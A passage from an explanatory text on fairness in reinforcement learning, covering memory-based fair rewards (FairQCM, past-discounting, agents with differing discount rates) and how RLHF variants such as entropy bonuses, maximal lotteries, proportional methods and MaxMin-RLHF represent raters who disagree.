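| Nobody | A ahead | B ahead | C ahead |
| A | Broken | A and B ahead | A and C ahead |
| A and B | Broken | Broken | Nobody ahead |
| Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken |

The four states not shown follow the same pattern with the names swapped. Every change gives a reward of 1, except those that lead to "broken", which give 0. An agent that observes the machine's state therefore gets the highest return by never letting anyone get two ahead.

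The machine has eight states and 24 possible changes, while a table of rewards for every ten-round history would have 59,049 rows. Unlike in the clinic example, the designer doesn't have to work out a rota in advance. The program may serve the children in any order as long as each gets one doughnut before anyone gets the next, and it can change the order from one set of three to the next. For a periodic check, the machine also needs a counter that runs up to p and starts again.

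### Learning from invented records

Adding memory gives the program more situations to learn about. Alamdari and colleagues reduce the cost with a method called FairQCM, short for Fair Q-Learning with Counterfactual Memories. They adapted it from an algorithm for reward machines. In each round the program does the following:

1. It picks some alternative records of the past, besides the real one.
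2. It chooses an action on the basis of the real state and record, and carries it out.
3. It observes the next state, updates the real record and calculates the reward.
4. For each alternative record, it calculates what the updated record and the reward would have been after the same action and the same next state.
5. It updates its estimates with all these experiences, real and invented, as in ordinary Q-learning.

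Suppose the children have 2, 1 and 1 doughnuts, and the reward is the sum of ln(doughnuts + 1) over the children, a form of Nash welfare. If B gets the next doughnut, the totals become 2, 2 and 1 and the reward is 2.89. The program can also calculate that if the totals had been 3, 2 and 3, giving B the doughnut would have made them 3, 3 and 3, with a reward of 4.16.

The invented experience is as good as a real one because the record doesn't affect what happens next in the shop. An invented experience would be misleading if, for example, children stayed at home after eating three doughnuts. The program must also pick the alternative records before it sees the outcome. If it invented extra experiences only after winning a lottery, it would overestimate the chance of winning. With these precautions and standard conditions on exploration and learning rates, the estimates converge to the correct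 values.

In the first experiment, a shop bakes one doughnut per round for 100 rounds. Each of five customers is at the counter with probability 0.8, and a doughnut assigned to someone absent is wasted and earns no reward. FairQCM generates up to 32 synthetic records per round. Alamdari and colleagues compared it with programs that stored the totals, stored only each customer's lead over the worst-off, or stored totals but reset them to zero whenever all were equal. Another program used a recurrent neural network, which learns its own summary of the past. Over ten runs of 1,000 episodes each, FairQCM achieved the highest Nash welfare. The recurrent network did better than some of the others and was quicker to stop wasting doughnuts. FairQCM also came first in a smaller version with three customers and 12 rounds, which used tables of estimates instead of neural networks.

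The second experiment simulates a bank with four applicants, two in each group. The chance of repayment starts at 0.5 in one group and 0.9 in the other, then rises or falls by 0.1 after each loan. In each of 40 rounds, the reward is minus the difference between the number of loans each group has received so far, with a heavy penalty if the bank misses a profit target of 10 per cent. All the methods met the target, and FairQCM had the best fairness score.

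The lending result is better evidence than the doughnut shop result that the invented records help. In the doughnut shop, two of the rival programs couldn't have predicted the reward from what they stored, because equal leads can go with different totals. In the lending test, the reward depends only on the gap between the groups, and FairQCM stored the same record as one of its rivals. But FairQCM trained on batches of 512 experiences and that rival on batches of 64, so larger batches may explain part of the difference. The method needs less real experience but more computation per round. *Remembering to Be Fair Again* (Nagy, Yadala Chanchu and colleagues, 2025) is a later reproduction study.

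### Letting old allocations fade

Stored totals keep growing, and Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, argue that this makes long allocations impossible to learn. They propose to shrink each person's old total a little before adding what the person has just received:

new total = γₚ × old total + latest benefit

If γₚ is 0.9, an allocation loses half its weight in about 6.6 rounds, and no total can exceed 10 if nobody receives more than 1 per round.

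Fading makes the totals smaller, but by itself it doesn't reduce the number of possible records. With γₚ = 0.9, the 59,049 possible histories of ten rounds all produce different faded totals, whereas they produce only 66 different lists of ordinary totals. Rounding limits the number of records. If the program groups faded totals into intervals of one half, each child needs 20 levels, which makes 8,000 combinations for three children however long the process lasts.

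Fading also changes what counts as fair. In one of Kumar and Yeoh's examples, Alice is the only participant for ten rounds before Bob joins. If Alice received one item per round, a program that equalises full totals gives Bob the next ten. With γₚ = 0.9, Bob gets only five in a row before Alice gets another. Kumar and Yeoh reasonably think Alice shouldn't be heavily penalised for what she received in Bob's absence. But the formula would give the same result if Bob had been there all along and the program had given him nothing.

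The test had two goods per round and ten people, two of whom always valued the goods highly. A program with full totals learned to be fair when an episode lasted up to 500 rounds, but at 10,000 rounds it was no fairer than a program with no memory. Programs with faded totals learned to be fair at every episode length. A γₚ of 0.9 was enough for Nash welfare, but maximising the minimum required 0.99.

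Kumar and Yeoh's experiment doesn't establish their conclusion that discounting the past is a practical necessity. Every program trained for a million rounds, which is only 100 episodes when each episode lasts 10,000 rounds. And when the aim is to raise the minimum, the fairness reward for a round depends only on each person's lead over the worst-off and on what people receive in that round. A program could store those leads, which stay small when it allocates fairly, without discounting the past. Kumar and Yeoh compared full totals, faded totals and no memory, but didn't test this option.

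### Recipients with different discount rates

A program may need memory even if nobody cares who received what in the past. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, shows this for people who discount the future at different rates. His example is one person's choice between work and play, but the numbers apply equally well to two recipients. Ivy is impatient. She values an item at 0.5 and has a discount factor of 0.5. Pat values an item at 0.3 and has a discount factor of 0.9. One item arrives per day, and the program maximises the sum of their values:

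| Plan | Ivy | Pat | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Ivy | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always Pat | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Ivy once, then always Pat | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Ivy twice, then always Pat | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan gives Ivy the first item and Pat all the rest. But the choice and the numbers are the same on the second day, so the best plan is again to give Ivy that day's item and Pat all the later ones. If the program recalculates every day, it gives every item to Ivy, which has the lowest sum in the table.

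Pitis proves that the conflict is general. He starts from the assumptions of Harsanyi's theorem, discussed in the kidney case, so the combined value must be a weighted sum w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ with fixed weights. He also assumes that today's preferences about tomorrow's choice are the same as tomorrow's. Looking one round ahead, the first party's future value shrinks by γ₁ and the second's by γ₂, while the combined value has to shrink by a single factor γ. This requires

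w₁γ₁ = w₁γ and w₂γ₂ = w₂γ

so, unless a weight is zero, γ₁ and γ₂ must be equal.

The conflict disappears if the weights may depend on the past. After every round, the program multiplies each party's weight by that party's own discount factor. On the first day both weights are 1, so serving Ivy is worth 0.5 and serving Pat 0.3, and the program serves Ivy. On the second day the weights are 0.5 and 0.9, so serving Ivy is worth 0.25 and serving Pat 0.27. The program serves Pat that day and every day after, as planned. This takes one stored number per party, far less than a full history. When the discount factors are constant, as here, the weights depend only on the date, so the program needs only a clock.

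The result is consistent, but Ivy gets little from it. After ten rounds her weight is about 0.3 per cent of Pat's, although she wants that day's item as much as she wanted the first. Pitis agrees that the first day's preferences shouldn't govern everything that follows. One of his remedies resets the weights every N rounds, which here would give Ivy one item in every N. Another gradually replaces the original weights with newer ones. Both make the program's later actions somewhat less consistent with its plans.

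### What memory cannot repair

One could object that none of this is a limit on reward. If the state contains the whole history, any reward that depends on history is Markov, so the only difficulties are how the designer describes the state and how long the program takes to learn.

For requirements on what happens in each run, the objection is correct, at least when the number of rounds is limited, but it matters less in practice than it may seem to. More training can't make up for leaving the totals out of the state, and including everything may give the program too many situations to learn.

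The objection fails for requirements on chances or expected outcomes, for the same reason as in the kidney case. Alamdari and colleagues score a policy by the expected score of its histories,

Σ P(τ) F(τ)

where P(τ) is the probability of history τ and F(τ) its fairness score. If a program chooses at random which of two children gets a whole box of doughnuts, its score is therefore the average of the scores for always choosing A and always choosing B, whatever F is and however long the record. To require equal chances, the designer needs a constraint on the two expected totals, or a coin toss that takes place in the environment and appears in the record.

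The two kinds of requirement are easy to confuse when they use the same welfare function. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts with a program that has already learned to maximise total reward. The method adjusts the program's action probabilities as it runs, without retraining it, based on how much each user has received so far. The stated aim is to maximise the welfare of the expected returns, and the method adds the accumulated rewards to the state to make the problem Markov again.

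As with the traffic signal, this memory suits expected welfare, not the welfare of expected returns, which is the stated aim of Siddique and colleagues. Choosing at random who gets the box is perfectly fair under their aim, but a reward based on accumulated totals would penalise it because one child always ends up with nothing. They derive their adjustment from an approximation to the gain in welfare, so the method may still improve fairness in practice, but memory alone can't make the two aims the same.

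## A language model trained on people who disagree

In the earlier cases, a designer wrote the reward by hand. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead, which fits the reward to people's judgments. Those people often disagree. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) cite disagreement rates of 23 and 37 per cent in two earlier RLHF projects, even with trained raters.

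Suppose users ask a model what to cook for Sunday lunch, and it can suggest roast chicken (X) or vegetable curry (Y). Of the people who rate its answers, 60 per cent prefer X and 40 per cent prefer Y.

Training has three steps. The developer first trains the model on examples of good answers, which produces the reference model. The reference model then writes pairs of answers, raters pick the better one in each pair, and the developer fits a reward model to their choices. This is a second network that gives each answer y a score r(y), usually on the Bradley–Terry assumption that

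P(X preferred to Y) = exp(r(X)) / (exp(r(X)) + exp(r(Y)))

For the predicted probability that a rater picks X over Y to equal 0.6, r(X) must exceed r(Y) by ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.405. The gap would be the same if every rater were undecided and picked X six times out of ten, so the rewards can't be used to tell a divided population from an undecided one.

In the last step, the developer trains the model to maximise

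Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π_ref(y))

where π(y) is the probability that the model gives answer y, and π_ref(y) is the same probability for the reference model. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model has drifted from the reference model, and β is the penalty weight. The penalty discourages the model from exploiting mistakes in the reward model. The best policy makes π(y) proportional to

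π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

If the reference model gives both answers equally often, the trained model's odds of giving X are 1.5 to the power 1/β, where β is the penalty weight. It therefore gives X 60 per cent of the time when β is 1, 69 per cent when β is 0.5 and 98 per cent when β is 0.1. With no penalty it always gives X, and it would do so even if only 51 per cent of raters preferred X.

Here the prompt is the state and the answer is the action, so no Markov reward can make the 60:40 split the only optimum. The drift penalty can, because it depends on the model's own probabilities, as the clinic's entropy bonus does.

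### How an answer disappears

Collecting more comparisons would not make the model suggest curry as often as raters prefer it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) explains why by measuring concentration as the chance that two independent answers are the same. Two raters picked at random prefer the same dish with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, while two answers from the model at a penalty weight of 0.1 match with probability 0.97. More data and better training can bring a model closer to the policy that maximises its objective, but here that policy is itself too concentrated. The paper doesn't claim that such a policy is always more concentrated than people's preferences. At a penalty weight of 2, for example, the model would suggest chicken only 55 per cent of the time.

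Xiao and colleagues had shown in 2024 that the reference model can distort the shares even when the reward model is perfect. In the lunch example, chicken's share after training depends on its share before training:

| Chicken's share in the reference model | Penalty weight 1 | Penalty weight 0.5 | Penalty weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 2.2% | 37% |
| 10% | 14% | 20% | 86% |
| 50% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
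| 90% | 93% | 95% | 99.8% |

Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, where one answer almost disappears. (*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) uses the same term for what happens with no penalty.) They worry about minorities, but the top row shows that training can also leave the answer most people prefer rare if the reference model rarely gives it. For some prompts, a developer could find a weight that gives the right share, which is about 0.16 in the second row. But the developer has to use the same weight for every prompt, and the reference model favors one answer more strongly on some prompts than on others.

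Xiao and colleagues measured this in two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. When they drew two answers to the same prompt, the reference model usually gave one of them nearly all the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect length is partly responsible, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or parts of words). If each token has a probability of one half, ten extra tokens make an answer about a thousand times less likely.

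However, two texts of different lengths may recommend the same dish, so a lopsided pair doesn't prove that the model neglects an opinion. More direct evidence comes from a 2023 study that Xiao and colleagues also cite, in which Santurkar and colleagues found that language models often gave the dominant opinion a probability of over 99 per cent.

### Matching the raters' shares

Xiao and colleagues propose to replace the drift penalty with an entropy bonus, so that the model maximises

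Σ π(y) [r(y) − ln π(y)]

If the curry's reward is 0 and the chicken's is 0.405, then at a 60:40 split in the chicken's favour, the chicken's reward plus entropy bonus is 0.405 − ln 0.6 = 0.916 and the curry's is 0 − ln 0.4 = 0.916. The two totals are equal, so further training wouldn't change the split. Xiao and colleagues prove that no other bonus of this general kind reproduces the reward model's shares, apart from additions that don't affect the optimum. The weight on the entropy has to be exactly 1; with a weight of 0.1, the chicken's share would be 98 per cent again.

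In practice the bonus also encourages nonsense, because most strings of tokens are meaningless and the reward model was never trained to score them. Xiao and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is high when a model assigns low probability to its own text. OPT-1.3B had a perplexity of over 2,300 with the entropy bonus and about 7 with the ordinary penalty. They therefore apply the bonus only to answers that are reasonably likely under the reference model, and keep the drift penalty for the rest.

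This version reduced the divergence between the model's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. For Llama-2-7B, the reduction was about 30 per cent at a penalty weight of 1, but only 13 per cent at 0.1. At a weight of 1, its answers became more than twice as long. The test compares the model with a reward model, not with people, so it can't detect whether the reward model misrepresents them.

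### A third dish changes the winner

Misrepresentation is likely once there are more than two answers. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three colours, which we change here to dishes. Of five people, three are meat-eaters who prefer chicken to curry and curry to salad. The other two are vegetarians who prefer curry to salad and salad to chicken.

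Chicken beats each of the other dishes by three votes to two. But if raters compare every pair equally often, Bradley–Terry scores rank the dishes by their total number of wins, a voting rule known as the Borda count. Curry has seven wins, chicken six and salad two, so a model that maximises reward always suggests curry. Without the salad, it would always have suggested chicken. The meat-eaters can also get the model to suggest chicken by falsely claiming to prefer salad to curry. Chicken then still has six wins, but salad has five and curry four.

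Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose training models towards a maximal lottery, which is a lottery over answers that no other lottery can beat. If we draw one answer from the maximal lottery and one from any other lottery, a random person asked to choose between them will pick the first at least half the time. They cite a theorem that choosing by maximal lottery is the only randomised voting rule that satisfies a set of conditions adapted from Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about the limits of voting.

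They also prove that an existing training method aims at this lottery. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) fits a model that takes two answers and predicts the share of people who prefer the first. It then treats training as a game in which two policies compete to produce the preferred answer, and looks for the policy that no opponent can beat. Because the preference model doesn't give each answer a single score, it can represent preferences that form a cycle.

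Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the difference by training Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, on 2,048 simulated comparisons of colours. With the preferences above, the model trained with ordinary RLHF almost always chose the colour that stood in for the curry, while the model trained with a method from the Nash family almost always chose the majority's favourite. When three equal-sized groups had preferences that formed a cycle, the RLHF model settled on one arbitrary colour, and the Nash model chose each colour about a third of the time.

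Munos and colleagues argue that such mixtures better reflect the diversity of people's preferences. In their example, three types of people have preferences that together form a cycle. If one type makes up 32.3 per cent of the population and the others 33.8 per cent each, the Nash policy gives the three answers probabilities of 33.8, 33.8 and 32.3 per cent. Maximising reward would select only one answer, and a small change in the population could change which one.

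The lottery is fair to minorities in this example only because no answer has a majority over each of the others. When an answer does, a maximal lottery gives it probability 1. With just chicken and curry, the 40 per cent who want curry never get it, as would also happen if the model maximised reward.

### Giving each favourite its share

Proportional methods are meant to give each group's favourite answer a share that reflects the group's size. The simplest, random dictatorship, picks a person at random and gives that person's favourite answer. It would suggest chicken 60 per cent of the time and curry 40 per cent, with or without the salad.

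*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that no method can learn this rule from pairwise comparisons alone. Suppose half of one population ranks chicken first, curry second and salad third, and the other half has the reverse ranking. In a second population, half ranks curry first, chicken second and salad third, and the other half has the reverse ranking. Every comparison is a tie in both populations, but chicken is the favourite of half the people in the first and of nobody in the second.

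The comparisons do give an upper limit. Everyone whose favourite is chicken prefers it in every comparison, so their share can't exceed the smallest share of votes that chicken gets in any of them. Kim and colleagues call this limit uᵢ for answer i and set

π(i) = uᵢ / Σⱼ uⱼ

For the meat-eaters and vegetarians, the limits are 0.6 for chicken, 0.4 for curry and 0 for salad, so the method gives exactly the right shares:

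| Method | Chicken | Curry | Salad |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's actual favourites | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Maximising the fitted reward | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Matching the fitted reward model, as Xiao and colleagues propose | 38% | 51% | 11% |
| Maximal lottery | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Kim and colleagues' method | 60% | 40% | 0% |

When every comparison is a tie, the method gives each dish a third, so a dish that half the population likes best gets two thirds of its proper share. Kim and colleagues prove that no method using only comparisons can guarantee each group more than 2/M of its share when there are M answers. This limit is two thirds for three answers and a tenth for 20.

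The method also limits what a group can gain by lying about its preferences. If the group makes up a share w of the population, lying cannot raise its favourite's probability above (1 + w)/2. For the vegetarians, that limit is 70 per cent.

Proportional shares conflict with majority rule. If 60 per cent of people prefer chicken to everything else, majority rule requires chicken every time, while any proportional rule must sometimes give curry. Kim and colleagues therefore include a setting that can be adjusted gradually from one rule to the other. They tested it on the preferences of 1,297 people over 20 films. Under ordinary RLHF, people preferred the recommended film to a random one 78 per cent of the time, but at least one group's favourite never appeared. Under the most proportional setting, people preferred the recommended film 60 per cent of the time, and every group's favourite got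 at least 49 per cent of its proportional share on average.

The results for language models were weaker. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on questions about people's favourite colours. The most proportional setting gave the worst-served group only 9 per cent of its share. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common alternative to RLHF that skips the separate reward model, gave it almost nothing. On more realistic prompts, the worst-served group's figure rose from 13 to 14 per cent in one test and from 38 to 50 per cent in another. Kim and colleagues describe these findings as initial evidence. Another language model classified the answers, which added noise.

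A developer might instead represent the population by several rankings. *Proportionality in Ranking Compression* (2026) studies how to do this proportionally. It reports a negative result for the general case, but shows that one form of proportionality is always possible if preferences are single-peaked. Preferences are single-peaked when the options lie along a line, such as from mild to spicy, and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite.

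### Training for the worst-off group

Earlier work tried to protect minorities with the maximin rule from the traffic signal. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, begin with what they call an impossibility result for a single reward. They compare the best model trained for one group alone with the model trained on everyone's comparisons, scoring both by that group's own reward. Their Theorem 1 states that the gap is at least

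λ ε (1 − η) / (64 β² L D²)

Here η is the group's share of the population, and λ, L and D are constants that depend on the reward model and the training objective. With two groups, ε measures how much their preferences differ. The bound is therefore larger for a smaller or more unusual group. (The proof sketch squares the difference between the reward models, so ε and 1 − η should probably appear squared too. That would weaken the bound but not change its direction.)

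Any model that gives everyone the same answers falls short of a model made for one group. This includes a model trained by maximin, so the theorem isn't an argument for maximin in particular.

Chakraborty and colleagues don't assume the developer knows which group each rater belongs to. Their method starts with several reward models and assigns each rater to the one that best explains that rater's choices. It then refits each reward model to its raters' comparisons, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. During the final training, at each step it finds the group with the lowest expected reward and updates the language model to raise that group's reward.

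In the first experiment, 80 per cent of simulated raters wanted positive film reviews and 20 per cent wanted short ones. GPT-2 trained on a single reward wrote positive reviews that were too long. With maximin, it wrote reviews that were positive and short. This is a useful improvement, but the groups weren't really in conflict, since one review could satisfy both.

The second experiment used a larger model, Tulu2-7B, and groups with opposing preferences. As one group came to outnumber the other ten to one, a single reward model's accuracy on the smaller group's choices fell from 70 to 42 per cent, which is worse than guessing. Chakraborty and colleagues then measured how often GPT-4, standing in for a member of the second group, preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's:

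| Test | Maximin | Single reward, equal groups | Single reward, second group outnumbered 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair of groups | 60.0% | 52.0% | 45.1% |
| Second pair | 56.0% | 54.0% | 46.0% |
| Third pair | 55.6% | 52.6% | 45.0% |

The first group did slightly better under maximin than in the ten-to-one case, so the second group's gain didn't leave the first worse off. But the method learned its reward models from evenly divided raters, so the fairer comparison is with the middle column, where the improvement is between 2 and 8 percentage points. With only 50 test prompts, the smaller differences could be due to chance.

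If an answer is worth 1 to those who prefer it and 0 to everyone else, a model trained with maximin (without the drift penalty) suggests chicken and curry equally often. It would do the same if only 1 per cent of people wanted curry, because maximin ignores group size. Maximin also requires a common zero point for the groups' rewards, which comparisons don't provide. The developer has to choose one, and the choice can determine which group the training helps. For example, adding 5 to every reward in the vegetarians' reward model leaves its predictions unchanged, but it could make the meat-eaters appear worse off and turn the training in their favour.

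### A constraint on average harm

Language-model developers also use constrained training, though mainly to prevent harm. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) treats training as a constrained MDP. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) uses that formulation but leaves the model unchanged, applying the trade-off between reward and harm as the model generates text.

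Dai and colleagues asked raters to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. An answer counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. From these judgments they trained a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm, with a positive cost for harmful answers and a negative cost for safe ones. They wanted to maximise helpfulness while keeping the cost of *every* answer at or below zero, but this is hard to guarantee, so they limited the expected cost instead. Training alternated between updating the language model and updating a multiplier on the cost, like the one that enforced the clinic's quota.

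A limit on the average cost permits some harmful answers. If one answer in five has a cost of 4 and the others have a cost of −1, the average is zero. The harmful answers could all go to users who write in one dialect. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee how likely the trained model is to meet its limit, and seeks a high-confidence guarantee. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty in place of the adjustable multiplier.

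The same method could enforce fairness between groups, although none of these constraints addresses it. A threshold that requires curry at least 40 per cent of the time would give exactly the 60:40 split, even without a drift penalty. The difficulty is that there are many prompts. Suppose raters split 90 to 10 on a second, equally common prompt. The minority answers should then make up 25 per cent of all answers. A model with only this overall quota would fill it where that loses the least reward, as the clinic did across its departments. It would suggest curry half the time and never give the minority's answer to the second prompt.

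### Whether a user should get a random answer

The main objection to proportional answers is that they are wrong for questions of fact. If 40 per cent of raters believe that antibiotics cure colds, a proportional model will misinform two users in five. Xiao and colleagues accept this and want to match people's preferences only where there is no single correct answer. Somebody then has to decide which questions those are, and people disagree about that too. Facts need checking under either method, because a model that maximises reward would give a false answer every time if most raters believed it.

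For matters of taste, the lottery has a different cost. Suppose the users have the same preferences as the raters, and the model knows nothing about the person asking:

| Rule | Chicken-lovers who get chicken | Curry-lovers who get curry | All users who get their favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always suggest chicken | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| Proportional lottery | 60% | 40% | 52% |
| Equal lottery (maximin) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
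| Ask first, then suggest the favourite | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The proportional lottery gives curry-lovers a chance, but it pleases fewer people overall than always suggesting chicken. Unlike the coin toss for the kidney, it doesn't give everyone an equal chance. A user who asks only once may get the dish they like less, and two users who ask the same question will get different answers 48 per cent of the time.

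The last row is a strong objection to the case for lotteries. Giving one user a curry recipe takes nothing away from another, whereas a kidney can go to only one patient. If the state includes the user's preference, a Markov reward of 1 for suggesting their favourite is enough, and the best policy is deterministic. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey, describes methods that estimate a person's reward model from a handful of choices by assuming everybody's preferences combine the same few components.

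When the model has too little information about the user, it can offer both dishes. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) compares sets of responses, and in one version of its framework, each person judges a set by their favorite response in it. By that standard, a reply that includes both chicken and curry suits everyone.

Both remedies work better if the model hasn't collapsed onto one answer. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) proves that a model trained with a small enough drift penalty does worse than a system that chooses among possible answers afterwards, when judged by any standard that favours a different answer. If the model suggests chicken 98.3 per cent of the time, an app would have to draw 41 answers for an even chance of finding a curry for a vegetarian. If it suggests chicken 60 per cent of the time, two draws give a 64 per cent chance.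 So a 60:40 split can be useful inside the system even if no user should get a random answer.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2026, warns that each approach can fail. A varied answer may include views that nobody in the relevant population holds. A model that adapts to a user's demographic group may rely on stereotypes. This is a nuisance when a vegetarian wants lunch, but in career advice it would raise the same concerns as the hiring rule. A model can also match the population's overall shares while misrepresenting particular groups. For example, it could suggest chicken 60 per cent of the time by suggesting curry to two thirds of the chicken-lovers and chicken to all the curry-lovers.

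The case for lotteries is stronger when the same people use a model many times. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* notes that sampling from a mixture then preserves variety across the population, which is especially valuable in creative work. Novelists who ask for a plot, for example, probably don't all want the most popular one.

Conditioning on the user also fails when many people have to share one answer. Suppose a school asks the model to plan a single lunch for all its pupils. Knowing every pupil's preference doesn't settle what to cook, and the meal, like the kidney, can't be divided. The model can keep a record and plan chicken three weeks out of five if the school asks every week, but if it asks only once, the vegetarians have the same reason to want a random draw as the patient who needed the kidney.
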